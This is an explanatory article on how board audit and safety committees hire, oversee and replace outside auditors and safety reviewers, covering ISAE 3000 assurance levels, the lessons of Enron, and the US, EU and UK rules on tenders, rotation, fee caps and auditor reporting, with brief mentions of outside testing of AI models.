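# How board committees oversee outside auditors and safety reviewers in high-risk companies

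## What is a board committee, and what does an outside assurer do for it?

A board of directors oversees a company on behalf of its shareholders, who usually elect the directors. The board appoints a chief executive, who runs the business from day to day with the other managers. A board committee is a smaller group of directors who take on one part of the board's work, such as overseeing the accounts or plant safety, and report to the full board.

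Directors see little of a company's daily work, so their committees often rely on outside experts to check what managers tell them. The most familiar is the external auditor, an accounting firm that gives an opinion on a company's financial statements. Mining companies and nuclear operators bring in engineers to review dams and reactors, and some of the companies that train the most capable AI models now let outside organisations test those models. An outsider who does this kind of work is called an assurer. Assurance is an independent expert's conclusion, based on evidence, about whether a company's statement or system meets stated criteria. It matters most for high-risk companies, meaning those whose failure can seriously harm people who neither own the company nor buy from it.

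### Boards, independent directors and charters

Board structure varies by country. American companies have a single board, on which executives may sit beside outside directors. German companies above a certain size have a management board of executives and a separate supervisory board with no executives. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly high-income countries, wrote its 2023 corporate governance principles with the G20 to fit both structures. Under these principles, either kind of board is chiefly responsible for monitoring managers and achieving an adequate return for shareholders. In the United States, the detailed rules come from state corporate law (above all Delaware's), federal statutes and stock exchange listing standards, according to the draft *Corporate Governance Framework* (2025) from COSO, a private body sponsored by five American accounting, audit and finance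 associations.

An independent director is a board member with no job at the company and no material business tie to it. According to the OECD, national codes commonly also rule out ties to the company's managers, auditor or large shareholders and any pay beyond the director's fee, and many countries limit how many years a director can serve and still count as independent. A person can pass all these tests and still be too friendly with the chief executive, or know too little about the business, to object to anything. The OECD therefore suggests that codes also describe the qualities that make a director likely to exercise independent judgement.

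The board defines each committee's job in a written charter, which sets out the committee's purpose, who may sit on it, how it works and which matters it must bring back to the full board. The OECD recommends that boards publish each committee's mandate, and that committees have access to the information they need, adequate funding and the ability to engage outside experts. Funding matters because a committee without its own budget has to ask managers for the money to check on them.

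Committees monitor and advise, but the whole board remains responsible for decisions unless the law provides otherwise. Most countries have binding rules for the audit committee, a group of independent directors that oversees financial reporting and the external auditor. Banks and other financial companies commonly must have a risk committee as well. The OECD favors leaving most other committees to each company's discretion, and these usually include the safety committee, which oversees physical, technical or AI safety.

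### The three parties to an assurance

The most widely used general rules for assurance come from the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB), which writes standards for accountants around the world. Under its *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013) and the accompanying framework, every assurance engagement involves at least three separate parties. Suppose a company stores ammonia in tanks beside a town and states that over the past year it tested every pressure-relief valve as often as national regulations require. The company is the responsible party. The engineering firm that checks the statement is the practitioner, or assurer. The people who will rely on the result, perhaps the safety committee, an insurer and a regulator, are the intended users.

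The company may be one of the intended users but never the only one. The assurer cannot be a user or be responsible for the thing it checks. A person or body that IAASB calls the engaging party agrees the terms of the work with the assurer. Users and company can belong to the same organisation. IAASB gives the example of a supervisory board that wants assurance about information from the executive board. A board committee that reads a report on its own company's valves is in the same position.

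The assurer also needs suitable criteria, meaning benchmarks clear enough that different practitioners in similar circumstances would reach reasonably consistent results. The valve schedule qualifies because each test either took place on time or did not. The claim "Our site is safe" cannot be assessed until someone specifies what counts as safe. Whoever picks the criteria therefore partly determines the result before the assurer starts work. IAASB gives the example of customer satisfaction, which one company might measure by the complaints it resolves and another by repeat purchases within three months, with different results.

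In the valve example, the company measures the valves and the assurer checks the company's statement, which IAASB calls an attestation engagement. If the assurer measures the valves itself and reports the result, IAASB calls it a direct engagement. Much outside testing of AI models is closer to a direct engagement, because the testers produce the measurements themselves.

### Kinds of check and levels of assurance

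Companies use the words audit, review, certification, inspection and evaluation loosely, but each involves different work and gives the committee a different kind of conclusion. The wordings below are examples, and those for audit and review follow the usual form in accounting.

| Check | What the outsider does | Example of a conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Audit | Gathers enough evidence on the accounts to give a positive opinion | "In our opinion, the financial statements present fairly, in all material respects, the company's position." |
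| Review | Does less work on the accounts, mostly questions and comparisons of figures | "Nothing has come to our attention to suggest that the accounts are materially misstated." |
| Certification | Confirms that a product or management system meets a published standard, usually for a fixed term | "The site's safety management system conforms to the standard." |
| Inspection | Examines a particular object or place against requirements | "Valve 14 opened at the required pressure on 3 March." |
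| Evaluation | Tests what a system does or can do, with or without a pass mark | "The model completed 6 of the 20 hacking tasks." |

Inspection and certification belong to a tradition that engineers and standards bodies call conformity assessment, which is separate from accounting. According to BSI's *BS EN ISO/IEC 17000:2020 Conformity assessment*, a first, second or third party may carry it out. In practice, these are the maker, the buyer, and someone independent of both. A company's certificate for its own valves is a first-party document, so a committee should not treat it as independent.

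Accountants offer two levels of assurance. With reasonable assurance, the assurer reduces the risk of a wrong conclusion to an acceptably low level and states the conclusion positively. IAASB's model wording is "In our opinion, the entity has complied, in all material respects, with XYZ law". With limited assurance, the assurer does less work, accepts a higher risk of a wrong conclusion and states the conclusion negatively, saying that "nothing has come to our attention that causes us to believe" that the company has failed to comply. An audit gives reasonable assurance on financial statements and a review gives limited assurance on them, but assurers can give either level on other subjects, such as valves, emissions or a company's compliance with a law.

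To give reasonable assurance on the valve statement, the engineering firm must find out how the company controls its test records, judge whether those controls are well designed, and confirm that they exist by some means beyond asking the staff responsible. For limited assurance, the firm need only consider how the company prepares the statement, check where errors seem likely, and investigate further if something looks wrong. Limited assurance ranges from a little more than inconsequential to just short of reasonable, so a committee told only that a report "provides assurance" learns very little about how thorough the work was.

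Even reasonable assurance is not a guarantee, because assurers test samples and most of their evidence is persuasive rather than conclusive. The IAASB also limits a conclusion about a process to the period the assurer examined, so a clean report on last year's valve tests does not cover next year's. Investors face the same limit when they read audited accounts, but it matters more to a safety committee, whose main concern is future accidents.

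When the evidence goes against the company, the assurer can qualify its conclusion or give an adverse one. If evidence is missing, it can decline to give a conclusion. A committee may find it useful to define "adverse finding" broadly, as any conclusion that a statement is wrong or unsupported, or that a control does not work.

Evaluation is the loosest of the five terms. If the testers report only what they tried and what happened, their work resembles what accountants call agreed-upon procedures, in which the outsider follows steps agreed with the client and reports facts without a conclusion. IAASB does not count such work as assurance or consulting, and it tells practitioners to avoid the words "assurance", "audit" and "review" in these reports where they could confuse readers. This rule does not bind AI companies and evaluators who do not claim to follow IAASB's standards. Legara's *What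 boards should demand from AI*, a 2026 article for company directors, similarly distinguishes an AI audit, which examines a system against a standard, from AI assurance, the formal opinion that results. She regards ISAE 3000 as the natural framework for AI assurance but acknowledges that the AI-specific methods to use within it are still maturing.

### The hiring problem

Managers know more about the company than anyone who checks it. They keep the records and decide which employees an outsider may talk to. Unless someone stops them, they also choose the outsider, set the fee and decide whether to rehire the same firm. A manager who wants a favourable report can get one without bribing anyone, by picking a firm with a reputation for leniency, leaving the worst tank out of the scope, handing over documents late, or hinting that other work depends on goodwill. The firm can oblige him by checking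 less thoroughly, without telling any lies.

Professional rules deal with part of this. Accountants who give assurance must be independent in mind, meaning that no outside influence compromises their judgement, and independent in appearance, meaning that a reasonable observer who knew the facts would not doubt it. The IAASB also bars an assurer from giving a clean conclusion when the company withholds evidence the assurer needs. However, the IAASB lets the company that makes the claim hire the assurer, and treats this as ordinary, giving the example of a company that engages a practitioner to check its own sustainability report. An honest assurer can work well on those terms, but users cannot easily tell an honest assurer from an obliging one, since both may issue the same clean report.

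The usual remedy is to have someone other than the managers hire the assurer, and the independent directors on a committee are the obvious candidates. They can choose the assurer, approve the scope and fee, and hear the findings without managers present. Many countries require an audit committee with powers over the company's relationship with its external auditor. For safety reviewers, the choice often remains with the company.

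A committee does not fully remove the problem. The OECD notes that non-executive directors typically have less access to information than key managers, and recommends that they be able to speak to people such as the internal auditor and the chief risk officer, and to take independent advice at the company's expense. The company also still pays the assurer. Moving the decision from managers to directors removes the most direct conflict of interest but leaves a milder one, because directors may also prefer not to hear that a profitable plant should close.

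### The usual order of controls

People inside the company have usually checked the same thing before an outside assurer arrives. At the ammonia site, management's own controls come first. Operators test the valves, supervisors sign the records, and a safety department sets the schedule and follows up on late tests. Internal auditors then test those controls, perhaps by pulling forty records and watching a few tests. They are company staff who report to the board as well as to management. The outside engineers then examine their own sample. Finally, the committee reads both sets of findings, asks managers when they will replace the faulty valves, and checks later that they did.

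The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA) popularised a version of this scheme in its 2020 *Three Lines Model*, which gives the main roles to the governing body, management, internal audit and external assurance providers. The three lines are all inside the company. Managers and their risk and compliance staff fill the first and second, and internal audit is the third. The accounting firm CRI reports in *The IIA Updates Its Statement of Position on the Three Lines Model* that the revised model puts more weight on coordination, including shared planning between internal and external assurers. Shared planning avoids duplicate work, but if the outside engineers plan their tests from the internal auditors' list of hazards, both groups will miss whatever the list omits. AI companies have begun to adopt the same sequence in the voluntary White House accord of September 2026. Kumari's *US AI accord*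 describes it as running from internal controls to an internal team, then to an outside auditor or evaluator, and finally to an independent board committee.

The later checks depend on the earlier ones. Outside assurers can test only a sample, and IAASB notes that a company's internal evidence is more reliable when its controls over that evidence work. If operators fill in valve records without testing the valves, the records may look complete, and the committee may receive reassuring reports from both the internal auditors and the outside assurer. An outside engineer who opens a few valves is much more likely to catch the fraud, which is why IAASB considers evidence that the assurer obtains directly more reliable than evidence from asking questions.

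### When the harm falls on outsiders

In ordinary financial auditing, a bad report mainly hurts investors, who have some ways to protect themselves. Shareholders can vote against directors or sell their shares, and investors who relied on false accounts can sometimes sue. Directors' legal duties also broadly favour investors. The OECD principles require directors to act in the best interest of the company and its shareholders, while taking account of others, including affected communities. COSO's draft defines corporate governance partly by the aim of maximising long-term shareholder value, within ethical and legal limits.

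The family living beside the ammonia tanks has no vote at the company, may not know that a valve report exists, and may not count as one of its intended users. When many people might read a report, IAASB allows the assurer to limit the intended users to major stakeholders with significant and common interests. Britain's accounting institute, the ICAEW, advises in *Three-party relationship* that an assurer whose users are unidentified should accept the work only if it can identify a typical user, such as an investor. The choice of users affects what the report contains as well as who receives it, because IAASB treats an error as material if it could reasonably be expected to influence the intended users' decisions. An assurer who has only investors in mind could therefore leave out an error that would matter greatly to the neighbours but might matter little to an investor. The assurer does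 not necessarily owe a legal duty to every reader, even if anyone may read the report.

Shareholders can also have a financial reason to reject safety measures that would benefit the public. Suppose a company is worth $2 billion and has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of a release that would do $20 billion of damage. The expected damage is $20 million a year. Shareholders bear only about $2 million of it, because they can lose no more than the value of their shares. The other $18 million falls on people whom the company could never fully compensate. New valves that removed the risk for $5 million a year would cost far less than the damage they prevented, but more than they saved the shareholders. Economists call this the judgment-proof problem. A committee of independent directors who were loyal to the shareholders and well informed by their assurer could understand all of this and still reject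 the valves.

The example exaggerates the conflict for many real companies. Most accidents are small enough for the company to pay for, and shareholders also have reason to care about a serious one because it can drive away customers, close a site or lead to the prosecution of managers. Neighbours can sue over an injury, and regulators can act before anyone is hurt. But the conflict worsens as the possible damage grows beyond what the company could pay, as it does in the most dangerous industries. Boards can reduce it by instructing the committee, in its charter, to consider harm to the public even where the company would not bear the cost. They can also name a regulator or the residents' representatives among the intended users in the terms of the assurer's work. The IAASB's framework already allows such users to help decide what the assurer should examine.

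## How does an audit committee choose, pay and replace the auditor?

The collapse of Enron, an energy trading company, strongly shaped today's rules on hiring auditors. In November 2001 Enron admitted that it had overstated four years of profits by more than half a billion dollars, and in December it filed for bankruptcy. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, was one of the world's five largest accounting firms and had given clean opinions on its accounts throughout.

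In 2000 Enron paid Andersen $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other work. Andersen had also done much of Enron's internal audit for years, so it was partly relying on checks by its own staff. Several people in Enron's finance department had come from Andersen, including the chief accounting officer, Richard Causey. When Carl Bass, a technical expert at Andersen, objected to some of Enron's accounting, Enron complained, and Andersen took him off the account in early 2001.

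Enron had an audit committee chaired by a retired accounting professor. But one member earned $72,000 a year from Enron as a consultant, and another ran a cancer hospital that received money from Enron. Managers dealt with Enron's auditor, Andersen, day to day, while committee members had little contact with the firm outside formal meetings.

In June 2002 a jury convicted Andersen of obstructing justice by destroying Enron documents. The Supreme Court overturned the verdict in 2005 because the judge had given the jury wrong instructions, but by then the firm had lost its clients. Also in June 2002, a second huge fraud came to light at the telephone company WorldCom, another Andersen client. Congress responded in July with the *Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002*.

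### The American rules on who hires the auditor

Federal rules had previously required companies to disclose whether they had an audit committee and, if so, some details about it, according to a memo by the law firm Simpson Thacher & Bartlett. Section 301 of the new act told the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American markets regulator, to make stock exchanges refuse to list any company whose audit committee lacked certain powers. The SEC did so in 2003 through Rule 10A-3 (*Listing standards relating to audit committees* in the eCFR, the online text of federal regulations).

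Under Rule 10A-3, the committee is "directly responsible" for the auditor's appointment, pay, retention and oversight. The auditor reports directly to the committee, which also settles disagreements between the auditor and managers over financial reporting. The committee can hire its own lawyers and other advisers. The company must pay the auditor and these advisers the amounts the committee decides are appropriate.

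Every committee member must be an independent director. Apart from pay for board work, a member may not accept any consulting, advisory or similar fee from the company, directly or indirectly. Indirect fees include payments to the member's spouse or to a law firm or bank in which the member is a partner. These rules would have excluded the Enron director with the consulting contract. They do not mention donations to a hospital that a director runs, so the other Enron member might have passed this test.

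A member also may not be an "affiliated person", meaning someone who controls the company or is under common control with it. Anyone who owns 10% or less of the voting shares and is not an executive officer falls outside that definition. Owning more than 10% does not automatically disqualify a member.

Rule 10A-3 has several exceptions. A newly listed company needs only one independent committee member at first, a majority after 90 days and a fully independent committee after a year. Foreign companies may seat employee representatives who are not executives, as German companies often do, and some may use a separate board of auditors instead of an audit committee. The rule does not cover companies with no listed securities, even if their business is dangerous. The ultimate penalty for breaking the rule is removal from the exchange. Because removal would hurt the shareholders the rule is meant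 to protect, the exchange must first give the company a chance to correct the fault.

Shareholders have a smaller role in the American system than in Europe. Federal law does not require them to vote on the auditor, though many companies ask them to ratify the choice. Rule 10A-3 does not affect these votes, because it only divides responsibility between the committee and managers. If a company recommends an auditor to its shareholders, the committee must make the recommendation.

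### The American limits on what the auditor sells and how long people stay

Sections 201 and 202 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act limit the other services an auditor can sell to a company it audits. Section 201 bans eight kinds, including bookkeeping, the design of financial computer systems, valuations, legal services and outsourced internal audit. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which the act created to regulate auditors, can add to the list. The auditor may sell services that are not banned, such as tax advice, only if the audit committee approves them in advance, and the company must disclose those approvals to investors.

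The committee can let one independent member approve services between meetings, provided that the member reports each decision at the next scheduled meeting. Section 202 also allows the committee to approve small services late if they were overlooked. Suppose a company pays its auditor $4 million in a year and discovers that $150,000 of it was for a service that nobody recognised as non-audit work when the firm was engaged. That is below the limit of 5% of the year's payments, which is $200,000 here, so the committee can still approve the service if it is told promptly and acts before the audit ends.

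Sarbanes-Oxley does not cap the total amount of permitted non-audit work. A committee could approve tax advice worth more than the audit itself, and the main restraint would be that investors could see it. The act therefore relies heavily on the committee's judgement about services that are not banned.

Section 203 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act requires the lead and reviewing partners to leave an audit after five years. Section 206 bars a firm from auditing a company whose chief executive or senior finance officer worked on that company's audit for the firm within the previous year. Neither rule would have changed much at Enron. Richard Causey, its chief accounting officer, had left Andersen about a decade before the collapse, so the one-year gap would not have affected him, and Andersen could have kept the client indefinitely by changing partners.

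Congress also considered limiting how long a firm could audit one company. Supporters of a limit argue that a firm grows attached to a client it has served for decades and may not want to admit that its earlier opinions were wrong. Opponents argue that a new firm needs time to learn the business and may miss things in its first years. In section 207 Congress asked the Comptroller General, who heads its own audit office, to study the question. His 2003 report did not recommend compulsory rotation, and the United States still has no general limit.

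### The European Union's tender and term limits

The EU also chose to limit audit firms, through *Regulation (EU) No 537/2014* (2014), which followed a review of auditing after the 2008 financial crisis. The regulation covers "public-interest entities", which are mainly listed companies, banks and insurers, plus any others that a member state designates. It therefore applies to unlisted banks but usually not to unlisted chemical companies.

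Under Article 16, these companies choose a new auditor through a tender, a competition in which firms submit proposals. The audit committee is responsible for the tender. The tender documents must contain transparent and non-discriminatory criteria, and the rules may not exclude firms with a small share of the national market. The committee must validate the company's report on the result. It then recommends at least two firms to the board and states which it prefers and why. It must also declare that no third party influenced the recommendation.

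Requiring two candidates gives shareholders and the board a real alternative, although a committee could technically comply by pairing its favourite with a weak second choice. The board may propose a different firm from the one the committee prefers, but that firm must have taken part in the tender, and the board must explain its choice to the shareholders. The shareholders then vote. Article 16 also cancels any contract term that restricts the shareholders' choice, such as a loan clause that requires the borrower to use one of the largest accounting firms.

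Smaller public-interest entities in the European Union do not have to hold a tender. According to CEAOB (2021), the committee of European audit regulators, a company qualifies if it meets two of three size tests, including having fewer than 250 employees and a balance sheet of no more than €43 million. Some companies whose shares have a low total market value are also exempt.

Article 17 normally limits one firm to 10 years. Member states may allow up to 20 years if the company holds a public tender at the end of the first 10, or up to 24 if it then appoints two firms to audit jointly. A regulator can add two more years in exceptional cases. The firm then cannot audit the company again for four years. Key partners must leave the audit within seven years, compared with five for lead partners in America, and wait three years before they return.

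The auditor's fee cannot depend on the result of the audit. If one client provides more than 15% of the audit firm's income for three years in a row, the firm must tell that client's audit committee and discuss how to protect the firm's independence. The committee must then consider asking a second firm to review the audit before publication. If the client still provides more than 15% of the firm's income, the committee may keep the auditor for at most two more years.

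Article 5 bans a long list of non-audit services, including most tax advice, and the 70% cap applies to the rest. Once the auditor has sold such work for three consecutive years, its fees for that work in a year cannot exceed 70% of the average audit fee over the previous three. If Enron had paid a steady $25 million a year for its audit, a cap of this kind would have limited Andersen's fees for other work to $17.5 million, compared with the $27 million it received, but Andersen would still have had a lot of income to lose.

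Article 39 of Directive 2006/43/EC, rewritten in 2014, governs who sits on the audit committee. A majority of members, including the chair, must be independent of the company. At least one must be competent in accounting or auditing, and the members as a group must know the company's industry. Member states can waive the independence test if every committee member sits on the supervisory or administrative board, so the EU standard can be looser in practice than Rule 10A-3. Smaller companies may also let the full board do the committee's work.

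### The British standard

Britain kept most of the EU framework after Brexit. Listed companies must hold an audit tender at least every 10 years and change firms at least every 20. The Financial Reporting Council (FRC), which regulates British auditors, keeps the 70% cap in its ethical rules and generally limits the lead partner to five years.

The British approach differs most in its detailed description of how the committee should act. The FRC's *Audit Committees and the External Audit*, a minimum standard issued in May 2023, says that the committee, not the executives, should lead the tender, negotiate the fee and scope, and influence the choice of lead partner. All members should take part throughout, not just watch the final presentations. The committee may use company employees for research and evaluation, which is practical but gives managers some influence over what it learns.

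The standard tells committees to choose on quality, "not price or perceived cultural fit", and to consider a price-blind tender, judging the proposals before they see the fees. A firm that managers find easy to work with may seldom challenge them. A typical tender has three or four bidders, but a company can easily run short of eligible firms. If it uses one of the four largest accounting firms for its audit, another for tax planning and a third to build its financial systems, only one of the four may be free to bid. The FRC therefore expects the committee to manage these relationships years before a tender. When a suitable firm refuses to bid, the committee should ask why and remind the firm that it could lose other work from the company.

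These rules grew out of a study of the audit market by the Competition and Markets Authority, the British competition regulator. The FRC's *Feedback Statement and Impact Assessment* explained that the government intended to give a new regulator the power to make such requirements binding. For now companies must "comply or explain", meaning they may depart from the standard if they publish their reasons. According to the FRC's *Audit Committees* page, this applies to companies that follow the 2024 UK Corporate Governance Code, for financial years beginning on or after 1 January 2025. The standard was originally aimed only at companies in the FTSE 350, an index of the largest listed companies in London.

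The Code also applies on a comply-or-explain basis. White & Case's *Comparison of 2018 UK Corporate Governance Code and 2024 UK Corporate Governance* (2024) shows that the 2024 version replaced most of the detail on hiring auditors with a duty to follow the minimum standard. Under the Code, the committee should still have at least three independent non-executive directors, or two in smaller companies, and should not include the chair of the board. At least one member should have recent and relevant financial experience.

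| | United States | European Union | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who proposes the auditor | The audit committee | The board, after the committee recommends two firms and prefers one | The board, after the committee recommends two firms and prefers one |
| Who decides | The audit committee; a shareholder vote is optional | Shareholders | Shareholders |
| Term limit for the firm | None | 10 years; member states may allow 20 after a tender or 24 with joint auditors | 20 years, with a tender at least every 10 |
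| Term limit for the lead partner | 5 years | 7 years | 5 years |
| Limit on non-audit fees | No cap; some services banned, and the committee approves the rest | 70% of the average audit fee over three years; some services banned | 70% of the average audit fee over three years; some services banned |
| Committee membership | Independent directors only, with limited exceptions | Independent majority, which member states can waive in some cases | At least three independent non-executives, or two in smaller companies |

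The American committee has the most direct power, since it can appoint a firm without anyone else's approval. A European or British committee has to persuade the board and then the shareholders, and it faces stricter limits on the auditor's tenure and fees. Researchers have studied whether either arrangement produces better audits.

### An auditor tender from start to vote

Suppose the ammonia company from the previous section is listed in an EU country that lets an auditor stay for up to 20 years in total if the company holds a tender to keep it beyond 10. The company's financial year is the calendar year. Firm A first audited the accounts for 2019, so its first 10 years end with the accounts for 2028, and the company needs a tender for the 2029 audit. It invites Firm A, two other large firms, B and C, and a small firm, D.

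| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 18 January 2027 | The committee opens the tender and agrees the criteria: technical quality, independence and willingness to challenge managers, and knowledge of the chemical industry |
| 1 March 2027 | The company sends the tender documents to the four firms |
| March to May 2027 | The firms meet the finance staff and internal auditors and visit the ammonia site |
| 14 May 2027 | Firms A, B and D submit proposals, with their fees in sealed envelopes; Firm C declines |
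| 10 June 2027 | The three firms present to the whole committee, which scores them |
| 16 September 2027 | The committee validates the tender report and recommends B and A, with a preference for B |
| 14 October 2027 | The board agrees to propose Firm B |
| 11 May 2028 | Shareholders appoint Firm B at the annual meeting |
| 1 January 2029 | The first financial year that Firm B will audit begins |

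The process starts two years ahead partly because bidders may have conflicts of interest to resolve. Firm C provides the company with services that its auditor may not provide, and some of the EU's bans on these services also apply in the year before the first audited year. To be safe, Firm C would have to stop this work by the end of 2027. It decides the work is worth more than the chance of winning the audit, so it declines to bid. The committee asks for its reasons, as the British standard advises, but cannot force it to.

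The committee scores quality out of 100 before it opens the fee envelopes. Firm B scores 82 and bids €2.1 million a year, Firm A scores 76 and bids €1.7 million, and Firm D scores 75 and bids €1.8 million.

Firm A would have won if price had counted for 30% of the score. Under a common method, the cheapest bidder gets 100 points for price and the others get proportionately fewer, so A gets 100, B gets 81 and D gets 94. Firm A's total would be 0.7 × 76 + 0.3 × 100 = 83.2, compared with 81.7 for Firm B and 80.8 for Firm D. The company would save €400,000 a year but hire an auditor that the committee considered weaker.

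The finance director prefers Firm A, which is cheaper and already knows his staff. The board could still propose Firm A, because that firm took part in the tender, but the board would have to tell shareholders why it had rejected the committee's preference. It could not propose a firm that had not bid. The board follows the committee, and the shareholders approve Firm B. Firm A must give Firm B access to its earlier detailed reports to the committee, so the new team can draw on them.

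The EU rules are meant both to help smaller firms win work and to keep auditors independent, and Firm D's bid shows how these aims can conflict. If D earned €9 million a year from its other clients, this audit would provide €1.8 million of its €10.8 million income, or 16.7%. Once D had been above the 15% threshold for three years, the committee would have to consider whether D was too dependent on the company to criticise it.

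Firm B, which is much larger, faces the 70% cap. Its audit fees are €2.1 million in 2029, €2.2 million in 2030 and €2.3 million in 2031, and it sells the company some permitted non-audit services in each year. The cap therefore applies from 2032:

70% × (€2.1m + €2.2m + €2.3m) ÷ 3 = 70% × €2.2m = €1.54m

In 2032 managers want to buy €2 million of other services from Firm B. Of this, €300,000 is for checking a return to a regulator, a check that the law requires and that does not count towards the cap. The remaining €1.7 million is €160,000 over the cap, so the committee must refuse some of the work or send it to another firm. No cap applied in the first three years, when the committee's approval was the only control on the amount of permitted work. The cap rises with the audit fee, so a committee should look carefully at a proposal to raise the audit fee and spending on other services together.

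### Keeping the auditor or dismissing it early

Between tenders, the committee has to decide whether the auditor still deserves the job. Under the FRC's standard, it should look for times when the auditor challenged managers, and check whether the firm sent the senior people it promised in the tender. The committee should also read the regulator's inspection findings on the firm and ask the finance director and the head of internal audit for their views. Finance directors, however, may give poor ratings to auditors who made their work difficult.

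Managers may want to dismiss an auditor they dislike before its term ends. In America the audit committee makes that decision, and the company must report the change publicly within four business days and disclose any recent disagreements with the auditor. In the EU, Directive 2006/43/EC allows dismissal only on proper grounds, which do not include differences of opinion over accounting treatment or audit procedures. The company and the auditor must both explain an early departure to the national audit regulator. The regulator, or shareholders with at least 5% of the votes or capital, can also ask a court to dismiss an auditor if there are proper grounds.

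The managers could not dismiss Firm B for insisting that the ammonia company set aside more money to clean up its site. Investors with 5% of the shares could go to court if they thought Firm B had become too close to the managers.

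## What must the auditor tell the committee, and what happens when it finds wrongdoing?

A capable auditor helps a committee only if it reports what managers might prefer to leave out. Regulators therefore require auditors to tell the committee about a long list of matters. Securities laws also set out what an auditor must do when it finds that the company has broken the law and the directors do nothing.

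### What American auditors must report

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets out most of these duties in its standard *AS 1301*. At the start of the audit, the auditor tells the committee its strategy and timetable, the significant risks it sees, and how far it will rely on specialists, other firms and the company's internal auditors. It withholds details if disclosing them would make its tests less effective. It asks whether the committee knows of any possible violations of law. It must also disclose significant accounting questions it discussed with managers while seeking the job, because managers might have hired the firm for its answers.

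Later in the audit, the auditor gives the committee its view of the company's accounting policies, its unusual transactions and the estimates that depend most on managers' judgement. For example, if the ammonia company were listed in New York, the evidence might best support setting aside $40 million to clean up its site, $15 million for lawsuits and $10 million for unpaid bills, while managers choose $36 million, $12 million and $8 million. Each of the managers' figures is reasonable by itself, but all three are low, and together they raise profit by $9 million. If this pattern suggests bias, the auditor must tell the committee, even if it accepts every figure.

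The auditor also gives the committee a list of the errors that managers left uncorrected because they considered them immaterial, and warns that the causes of those errors could lead to material errors in future. It reports significant errors that the company corrected but might not have found without the audit. It must describe any significant disagreement with managers, even one they have since resolved, and any serious obstacle to the audit, such as late documents, unavailable staff or an unreasonably short deadline. If the auditor knows that managers consulted another accounting firm about an issue, and the auditor has concerns about that issue, it must give the committee its own view.

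The auditor must report all of this before it issues its opinion. It can report orally if it keeps a record, and can alert the committee's chair first if a matter is urgent. Managers may present the accounting policies and estimates themselves if the auditor takes part in the discussion and fills any gaps. The committee may therefore hear the managers' explanation before the auditor's doubts. PCAOB staff still find many failures to comply with these rules, according to their note *Audit Committee Communications*.

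### Critical audit matters and the European report

Investors see a small part of what the auditor tells the committee. Since 2019 the PCAOB has required auditors of the largest American companies to describe "critical audit matters" in their public reports, and it extended the rule to most other listed companies at the end of 2020. A matter is critical if the auditor told the committee about it, or should have, and if it relates to material accounts or disclosures and involved especially challenging, subjective or complex judgement by the auditor. The auditor explains why each matter was difficult and how the audit addressed it.

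The ammonia company's clean-up estimate would probably qualify as a critical audit matter. This does not mean that the figure is wrong, and auditors often describe similar matters in similar words from year to year. But the auditor must show the committee a draft of the public report, which gives the committee a reason to ask about a subject before shareholders do.

In the European Union, Article 11 of Regulation 537/2014 requires the auditor to give the committee a separate written report no later than the public audit report (Chartered Accountants Ireland, *Auditing and Assurance Standards and Guidance*). The report must explain the results of the audit, declare the firm's independence and name the key partners (Better Regulation, *Article 11 Additional report to the audit committee*, which reproduces the British version).

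Article 11 requires some information that AS 1301 does not. The auditor must state its materiality threshold, the size of error it considers large enough to matter, as a figure and explain how it chose it. It must list significant weaknesses in financial controls and state whether managers have fixed them. It must also report significant suspected breaches of law and state whether the company supplied every document and explanation the auditor asked for. Audit regulators can ask for the report.

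The public audit report must confirm that the auditor's opinion is consistent with its private report to the committee, according to a factsheet from the accounting firm KPMG (2016). An auditor that gave the public a more favorable opinion than it gave the committee would therefore be making a false statement. Shareholders still do not see the private report, so they depend on the committee to act on it.

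### Material weaknesses and how a committee follows them

Section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act covers a company's controls over financial reporting, such as the checks that stop one employee from recording a fake sale. Managers assess these controls every year under section 404(a), and the auditor gives its own opinion on them under section 404(b). In 2010, Congress exempted companies with less than $75 million of publicly held shares from section 404(b), and in 2020 the SEC extended the exemption to most companies with revenue below $100 million. Newly listed companies can also be exempt for up to five years.

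The most serious finding is a material weakness, which the PCAOB defines as a deficiency, or a combination of deficiencies, that leaves a reasonable possibility that the company will not prevent or detect a material misstatement in time. A significant deficiency is less severe but still deserves the committee's attention. The auditor must report both to the committee in writing. If the auditor concludes that the committee itself oversees financial reporting badly, it must write to the full board.

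A single material weakness requires an adverse opinion on the controls, but the accounts can still receive a clean opinion. Suppose that in January 2027 the auditor finds that one engineer calculates the ammonia company's clean-up costs in a spreadsheet that nobody checks, and that the figure for 2026 is $9 million too low. The company corrects the figure, so the accounts are right, but its own controls would not have caught the error.

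The committee should then ask managers for a plan with a named person in charge, a deadline and a test of success. The company might have a second engineer recalculate the costs each quarter and an accountant compare them with contractors' quotes. If the new check starts with the June figures, internal auditors can test it in June and September, and the outside auditor can test it before year-end. If it starts in December, there may be too little evidence that it works, and the weakness may stay open for another year. A company that wants to show investors sooner that it has fixed the problem can pay its auditor for a separate report.

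The committee should also ask why nobody checked the spreadsheet. If the finance department has too few people, other estimates probably have the same problem.

The auditor's opinion describes the controls on the last day of the financial year. A company can therefore have a material weakness in May, fix it by December and receive a clean opinion. The opinion covers only controls over financial reporting. If operators stopped testing the ammonia valves, the auditor could still give a clean opinion on the company's controls, unless the failure made the accounts wrong.

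### Private sessions and the committee's check on the auditor

AS 1301 does not require the auditor to meet the committee without managers, but the New York Stock Exchange requires the audit committees of its listed companies to meet separately and periodically with managers, the internal auditors and the outside auditor. In Britain, FRC guidance recommends that the committee meet the auditor without managers at least once a year.

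In private sessions with the auditor, the committee can ask whether managers tried to narrow the work, which estimate the auditor would have set differently, and whether the finance staff are competent. Many committees hold a private session at every regular meeting so that managers do not take a request for one as a sign of trouble. But the auditor still needs managers' cooperation afterward, and a partner who wants to keep the client may soften a criticism even in private.

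The committee must also judge whether the auditor is doing its job well, partly to decide whether to keep it. The PCAOB inspects the largest firms every year and smaller ones at least every three years. It publishes the serious failures it finds but does not name the audited companies. It keeps its criticisms of a firm's quality controls private unless the firm fails to address them within a year.

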